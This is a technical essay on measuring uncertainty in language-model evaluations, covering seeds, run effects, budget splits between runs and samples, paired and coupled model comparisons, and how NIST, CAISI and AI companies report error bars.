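Errors that several results share do not make them disagree, so *Titanic overconfidence* (2026), on measurement in semiconductor manufacturing, treats an estimate of dark uncertainty as a lower bound. In model evaluation, such errors include a judge's leniency in every run and a mistake in the answer key. Vaghasiya and colleagues found a task in the agent test τ²-Bench that requires the reply to contain "1628", although the correct total was $708, so a model that answers correctly fails it in every run. Among the 112 τ²-Bench tasks they checked, the official grading wrongly failed eight and wrongly passed three. If the same errors recur in every run, the score is always about 4.5 points too low.

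Reusing a seed can make the comparison meaningless. If every request in every run uses seed 42, the runs repeat the same random draws and give nearly identical outputs, apart from small changes due to rounding. An evaluator who divides by the naive standard error gets a Q near zero and may mistake it for excellent agreement. The output noise estimated from the repeated answers is also near zero, which shows that the runs are copies. With five independent runs and the correct standard error, Q falls below 0.3 only about 1% of the time, so a very small Q deserves as much attention as a large one.

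The test can also miss a seed that all questions share but that changes between runs, because the seed's effects may cancel in the total, as they did in Ali's shared-seed experiment. Only the comparison between questions revealed the link there. Such a link could still badly affect the score on a subset of questions whose correct answers mostly have the same letter.

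## Reporting scores and designing runs

An evaluator can easily avoid a shared seed or a sorted question list before a run, but may be unable to correct for either afterwards.

### Setting up the run

Each output needs its own seed so that no two outputs use the same random numbers. The evaluator can compute the seed from the run, question and attempt numbers, which keeps the run reproducible.

An evaluator should send the questions in random order and, when comparing two models, alternate their requests so that any drift affects both. Order also matters when a judge grades several items in one prompt. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026) modelled each verdict as depending on the verdicts before it. In 100 newly shuffled batches, 34 of 36 measured frequencies of one verdict following another fell within this statistical model's 95% prediction intervals. The paper analyses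 shuffling the items and averaging the grades, so that no method benefits from a fixed place in the order.

Runs are independent only if each one samples afresh everything that could have varied. That means using new seeds, an empty cache, a clean environment and a different time of day. If five runs start in the same minute, a single fault at the provider may affect all of them.

If a claim is meant to hold for any reasonable prompt or judge, the runs should use several of each. *CyclicJudge* (2026) assigns judges to test scenarios in rotation. When each output gets one grade, rotating three equally priced judges costs no more than using one, and it cuts the variance from differences in the judges' overall leniency to a third.

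Finally, the evaluator should keep records that allow later checks. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends keeping full logs of the model's and the judge's outputs and recording the model version, provider, code version and settings. For clustering and binning, the evaluator should also record each output's seed, when the server processed the request, the endpoint, the judge and, if the provider reveals it, the batch.

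### Dividing a budget between runs and samples

With R runs of n samples each, and new questions in every run, the variance of the overall mean is

τ²/R + σ²/(Rn)

When the total number of outputs, Rn, is fixed, the second term is constant, so using more, shorter runs always lowers the variance. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe (2026), in *Realized versus Population Reliability*, prove the equivalent result for prompts, that one output per prompt gives the smallest variance if only outputs cost money.

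Starting a run usually costs something too. Suppose each run has a fixed cost F and each output costs c. A budget C then pays for C/(F + cn) runs, and the variance becomes

(F + cn)(τ² + σ²/n)/C

Multiplying out the brackets gives one term that grows with n, cτ²n, and one that shrinks, Fσ²/n. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at

n* = √[(F/c) × (σ²/τ²)]

This is Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe's formula with runs in place of prompts. The budget C does not appear in it, so an evaluator with more money should buy more runs of the same length.

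For a model with 60% accuracy and a run effect of 2 points, σ²/τ² is 600. If starting a run uses as much of the budget as 150 outputs, n* is √(150 × 600), or 300. A budget equivalent to 10,000 outputs then allows about 22 runs. The table shows other ways to divide this budget. The last column gives the typical half-width of an interval based on the run scores alone, which is the standard error times the t value for R − 1 degrees of freedom.

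| Runs | Outputs per run | True standard error (points) | Half-width of 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,850 | 2.06 | none available |
| 2 | 4,850 | 1.50 | 19 |
| 5 | 1,850 | 1.03 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 850 | 0.83 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 350 | 0.74 | 1.5 |
| 40 | 100 | 0.84 | 1.7 |

Two runs give a better score than one but almost no information about its error. Beyond ten runs the gains are small.

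Evaluators rarely know τ in advance, but a guess that is wrong by a factor of two raises the standard error in this example by only 4% to 6%. A pilot of a few runs can easily produce an estimate of zero, which is much worse because it makes n* infinite and puts the whole budget into one run. Assuming a run effect of 1 or 2 points is safer than using that estimate. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites a related finding by Cai and Rafi that planning from the noisy variances of a small pilot can be less efficient than a balanced split.

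The formula also assumes a large supply of questions. If the benchmark has only 1,000, every question should appear once before any appears twice, at least when the claim is about new questions. *CyclicJudge* recommends the same order for its scenarios. *Agentic RAG Evaluation* (2026) includes two designs with almost the same total number of agent attempts. One has 446 questions with two attempts each, and the other has 298 questions with three attempts each. If two attempts at a question have a correlation of 0.5, the second design has a third more variance.

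Once an evaluator has used all the available questions, they should vary something else. Messing simulated budgets for MMLU and found that if an evaluator only added questions, the error stopped falling when the questions ran out. Messing's own plan then used the remaining calls for new prompt wordings.

When questions are built from templates, the plan should also include the number of templates. Qiu considers a team that can run at most 100 problems from GSM-Symbolic and wants a standard deviation of at most 4 points. Using a pilot, Qiu predicted a standard deviation of 3.9 points for 50 templates with two variants each. The held-out scores matched this prediction, so the team would not need 100 templates. Qiu recommends using at least 15 source questions in the pilot, because smaller pilots were much less reliable.

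### What to report

A reader can judge an interval only if the evaluator states the target quantity, the numbers of questions, outputs per question and runs, the grouping assumed, the formula used and the conditions held fixed. Here is a poor report of an invented score:

> Model A scores 60.0 ± 0.7%.

An adequate report of the same data might read:

> Model A answered 60.0% of questions correctly (95% interval 56.9% to 63.1%). This score estimates its accuracy on new questions from the same source, under ordinary serving conditions. We ran the evaluation five times on different days, each time with 1,000 new questions, one output per question and a separate seed for every output. The runs scored 57%, 61.5%, 59%, 63.5% and 59%. To calculate the interval, we assumed that the runs were independent but allowed for any correlation between results within a run. The half-width is 2.78 × 2.5/√5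 = 3.1 points, where 2.5 is the standard deviation of the run scores. We kept the prompt, temperature, model version and answer key the same, so the interval does not cover changes to them.

The 0.7 in the poor version is the naive standard error for 5,000 pooled outputs. A reader who mistakes it for a 95% interval will get a range four and a half times too narrow, partly because the evaluator ignored the differences between runs and partly because the error bar is unlabelled.

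Error bars of one standard error on each side contain the true value only about 68% of the time, even when the standard error is correct. A 95% interval is about twice as long. In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo (2026) argues that readers treat both kinds of bar as near-certain limits, so developers should plot 95% intervals and label them. When the standard error is estimated from only five runs, bars of one standard error contain the true value about 63% of the time and bars of 1.96 standard errors about 88%, so the adequate report uses 2.78 to reach 95%.

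Leaving out the target can mislead readers as badly as leaving out the label. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe used a pilot to choose one answer for each AIME problem, then tested whether Claude Haiku 4.5 gave that answer more than half the time. The test certified a majority on 24% of the problems, but the chosen answer made up only about 42% of the outputs when averaged over all the problems. Each certificate could be correct for its own problem without supporting a claim about AIME problems in general.

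### Comparing two models

Separate error bars on two models' scores are a poor guide to whether the models differ. If the scores are independent with equal standard errors and their one-standard-error bars just touch, the p-value for the difference is about 0.16. If their 95% intervals just touch, it is about 0.006. Both p-values change if the models answered the same questions.

Let r be the correlation between two models' scores across questions. If each score has a standard error of SE, the standard error of the difference is

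SE × √(2(1 − r))

Anthropic reports that frontier models' scores on the same questions have correlations between 0.3 and 0.7 on popular evaluations. For two models near 60% on 1,000 shared questions, the standard error of the difference is 2.2 points if the evaluator ignores the pairing, 1.8 at a correlation of 0.3, and 1.2 at 0.7. Accounting for the pairing requires only each model's score on each question. Anthropic recommends publishing the difference, its standard error and confidence interval, and the correlation.

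Testing both models on the same questions does not remove a run effect. If the evaluator tests one model on Monday and the other on Tuesday, and each session has its own shift with a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error of 1.2 points rises to 3.1. Alternating requests between the models within one session cancels any shift that affects both equally, such as a memory shortage on the evaluator's own machines, but not a fault at one model's provider. Comparisons between providers therefore still need several sessions. The evaluator can then compute one difference per session and base the interval on those differences.

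#### Sharing the random numbers

In *coupled generation*, two models answer the same questions using the same random numbers. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) first considers two identical models. Their answers always match when they share random numbers, but sometimes differ when they don't, and it then takes many samples to establish that neither model is better.

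The method requires a sampler that, given the same random numbers, still selects a token if that token's probability rises and the others fall. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and model A is right 60% of the time and model B 50%. If the models are sampled separately, the difference between their scores has variance 0.24 + 0.25, or 0.49. If they are coupled by using the same random numbers, B is never right when A is wrong, and A alone is right 10% of the time. The variance is then 0.1 − 0.1², or 0.09, so the evaluator needs less than a fifth as many samples for the same precision. The expected difference is 10 points either way, because coupling doesn't change either model's distribution of answers.

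Coupling helped less with real models. When Corvelo Benz and colleagues compared two small Llama models on MMLU questions about college computer science, coupling needed 40% fewer samples to reach an error of about 3.4 points. The saving rose to 75% for sufficiently similar models and nearly disappeared for very different ones.

Coupling two models still allows each output within a run to have its own seed, because the models share a seed only when they answer the same question. Coupling requires that the models have the same vocabulary and that the evaluator can control the sampler, which outside evaluators of commercial models usually can't do.

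Coupling can change a ranking when the score is a *win rate*, the share of comparisons in which a model's answer beats another's. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give an example with three models and two prompts, where each prompt has one better and one worse answer.

| Model | Chance of better answer, prompt 1 | Chance of better answer, prompt 2 | Average win rate, separate | Average win rate, coupled |
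|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 100% | 15.5% | 5.3% |
| 2 | 48% | 90% | 15.7% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 50% | 89% | 16.2% | 3.0% |

Even with unlimited data, model 3 ranks first under separate sampling and model 1 ranks first under coupling. Separate sampling produces many wins by luck on the first prompt, and a win rate counts these without subtracting the matching losses. The ranking under coupling matches the models' average chances of giving the better answer, which are 70%, 69% and 69.5% for models 1, 2 and 3. In this setting, ranking by wins minus losses would give the same order under both methods.

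Corvelo Benz and colleagues also compared six versions of Llama on 500 real user questions, with GPT-4o as the judge. Under separate sampling, an 8-billion-parameter model and a compressed copy of it tied for first place, with win rates of 38.6% and 38.3%. Under coupling, the original ranked first alone, with 36.7% against the copy's 35.6%. Coupling broke a tie in the real data but reversed no pair. For average scores, coupling improves precision. For win rates, it changes the quantity being estimated, so the evaluator should state which kind of sampling produced the win rates.

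#### Gaps on a leaderboard

Comparing more models also makes it more likely that some gap between their scores is due to chance. Shreyas Chandrahas, who wrote the Python library *evalci*, used it to re-examine the MMLU scores of nine models in the Llama 3 technical report. The nine models form 36 pairs, so Chandrahas applied Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, were not significant (adjusted p = 0.065 for each).

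Chandrahas had only the total scores, so the analysis treats all 14,042 answers per model as independent and ignores the pairing. By the normal approximation, each of the three gaps would be significant without the correction, with p between about 0.02 and 0.03. Pairing with a correlation of 0.5 would make all three significant even after the correction. Chandrahas therefore calls three an upper bound, but this holds only if the answers are independent and the setups match. If prompts or serving conditions shifted each model's score by a standard deviation of 1 point, the standard error of a difference would be 1.4 points from those shifts alone, which is more than any of the three gaps.

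*evalci* also includes paired tests for evaluators who have the individual answers. Its standard results table has columns for the question, model, score, benchmark subset and repeat number, but none for the run, time or server, so an evaluator who wants to check for a run effect has to keep those labels separately.

### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Official guidance now calls for error bars but leaves much of the calculation to the evaluator. The Network recommends several trials per question and accepts standard errors, confidence intervals or their Bayesian equivalents. It also warns about batching at temperature zero and differences between providers.

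NIST's report AI 800-3, from February 2026, focuses on which quantity an evaluation is meant to estimate. It notes that two AI models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, and it asks evaluators to choose an explicit statistical model and disclose its assumptions. NIST favours generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together. These can give narrower intervals but require stronger assumptions. NIST uses them to separate the variance between questions from the variance within questions. To detect a run effect, evaluators would also need to add a term for the run and use data from more than one run.

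*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), uses one-standard-error bars in its charts of benchmark scores and 95% intervals in its charts of capability over time, and labels both. Its main results table, however, gives scores with a ± that the caption does not define. For SWE-bench Verified, where GLM-5.2 scored 75.3 ± 2.0 on 489 tasks, the ± 2.0 matches one naive standard error. On a mathematics test with 30 problems, GPT-5.5 scored 100.0 ± 0.0; the estimated error is zero because every answer was right.

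The standard errors reported for ExploitBench, a test of how well models attack software, may be much too small for claims about new vulnerabilities. The test has 41 vulnerabilities and awards up to 16 flags for progress on each. The four models' standard errors, 0.9 to 1.1 points, are what the naive formula gives for about 2,000 independent outcomes, roughly three times 41 × 16, though CAISI may have calculated them another way. Flags for successive stages of one attack are unlikely to be independent. If scores had a standard deviation of 25 points across vulnerabilities, the standard error for claims about new ones would be 3.9 points.

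CAISI describes the conditions it held fixed more thoroughly. It names the processors and number format it used to serve GLM-5.2, and it reproduced two of the developer's own scores to rule out configuration errors. It also reports that mathematics scores were 5% to 10% lower without a prompt supplied by Z.ai. The stated errors for GLM-5.2 on those tests are 0.8 to 1.4 points, so the choice of prompt changed scores by several times the variation that the error bars cover.

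AI companies disclose less about their error bars. Arawjo found that most published bars showed standard errors, often without a label. Anthropic described some of its bars as coming from "bootstrap sampling within problems", but did not say whether they were standard errors or intervals. Taken literally, that procedure resamples each problem's answers but not the problems themselves, so it measures only the noise on a fixed set of problems. Arawjo found only one report that used 95% intervals as error bars, from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. In September 2026, Anthropic described a small drop in one model's factual accuracy as "within error bars".

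Some companies repeat their runs. According to Digital Applied (2026), the coding scores in Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 are mostly averages over five trials, while competitors' figures come from their own system cards. Averaging reduces the noise in Anthropic's scores but doesn't remove differences in prompts and software between companies. Readers also cannot make a paired comparison without the scores for each question.

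### The cost of repetition

An evaluator can split the outputs planned for one run among ten runs, so ten runs need not take ten times the budget. In the earlier example, using ten runs cut the true standard error from 2.06 to 0.83 points, and starting them used 15% of the budget.

The objection is stronger for small, expensive benchmarks. For the 95 tasks of LiveMCPBench, a run effect of 2 points would raise the standard error only from 4.7 to 5.1 points, so adding tasks would help more than adding runs. At 60% accuracy, a run effect of 2 points is as large as the sampling error when a run has 600 samples, and a run effect of 1 point is as large when it has 2,400.

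If the model answers with a single letter and no reasoning, Anthropic suggests scoring each question by the probability the model assigns to the correct letter, which removes sampling noise without repeated runs. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) narrows the interval when repeated runs on the same tasks agree. This is risky unless the evaluator has ruled out caching and reused seeds, either of which could make the runs agree.

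The Network leaves open what evaluators with little money should prioritize. Someone who can afford only one run can at least state that the interval applies to that run's conditions, and report a wider interval beside it that assumes a plausible run effect.
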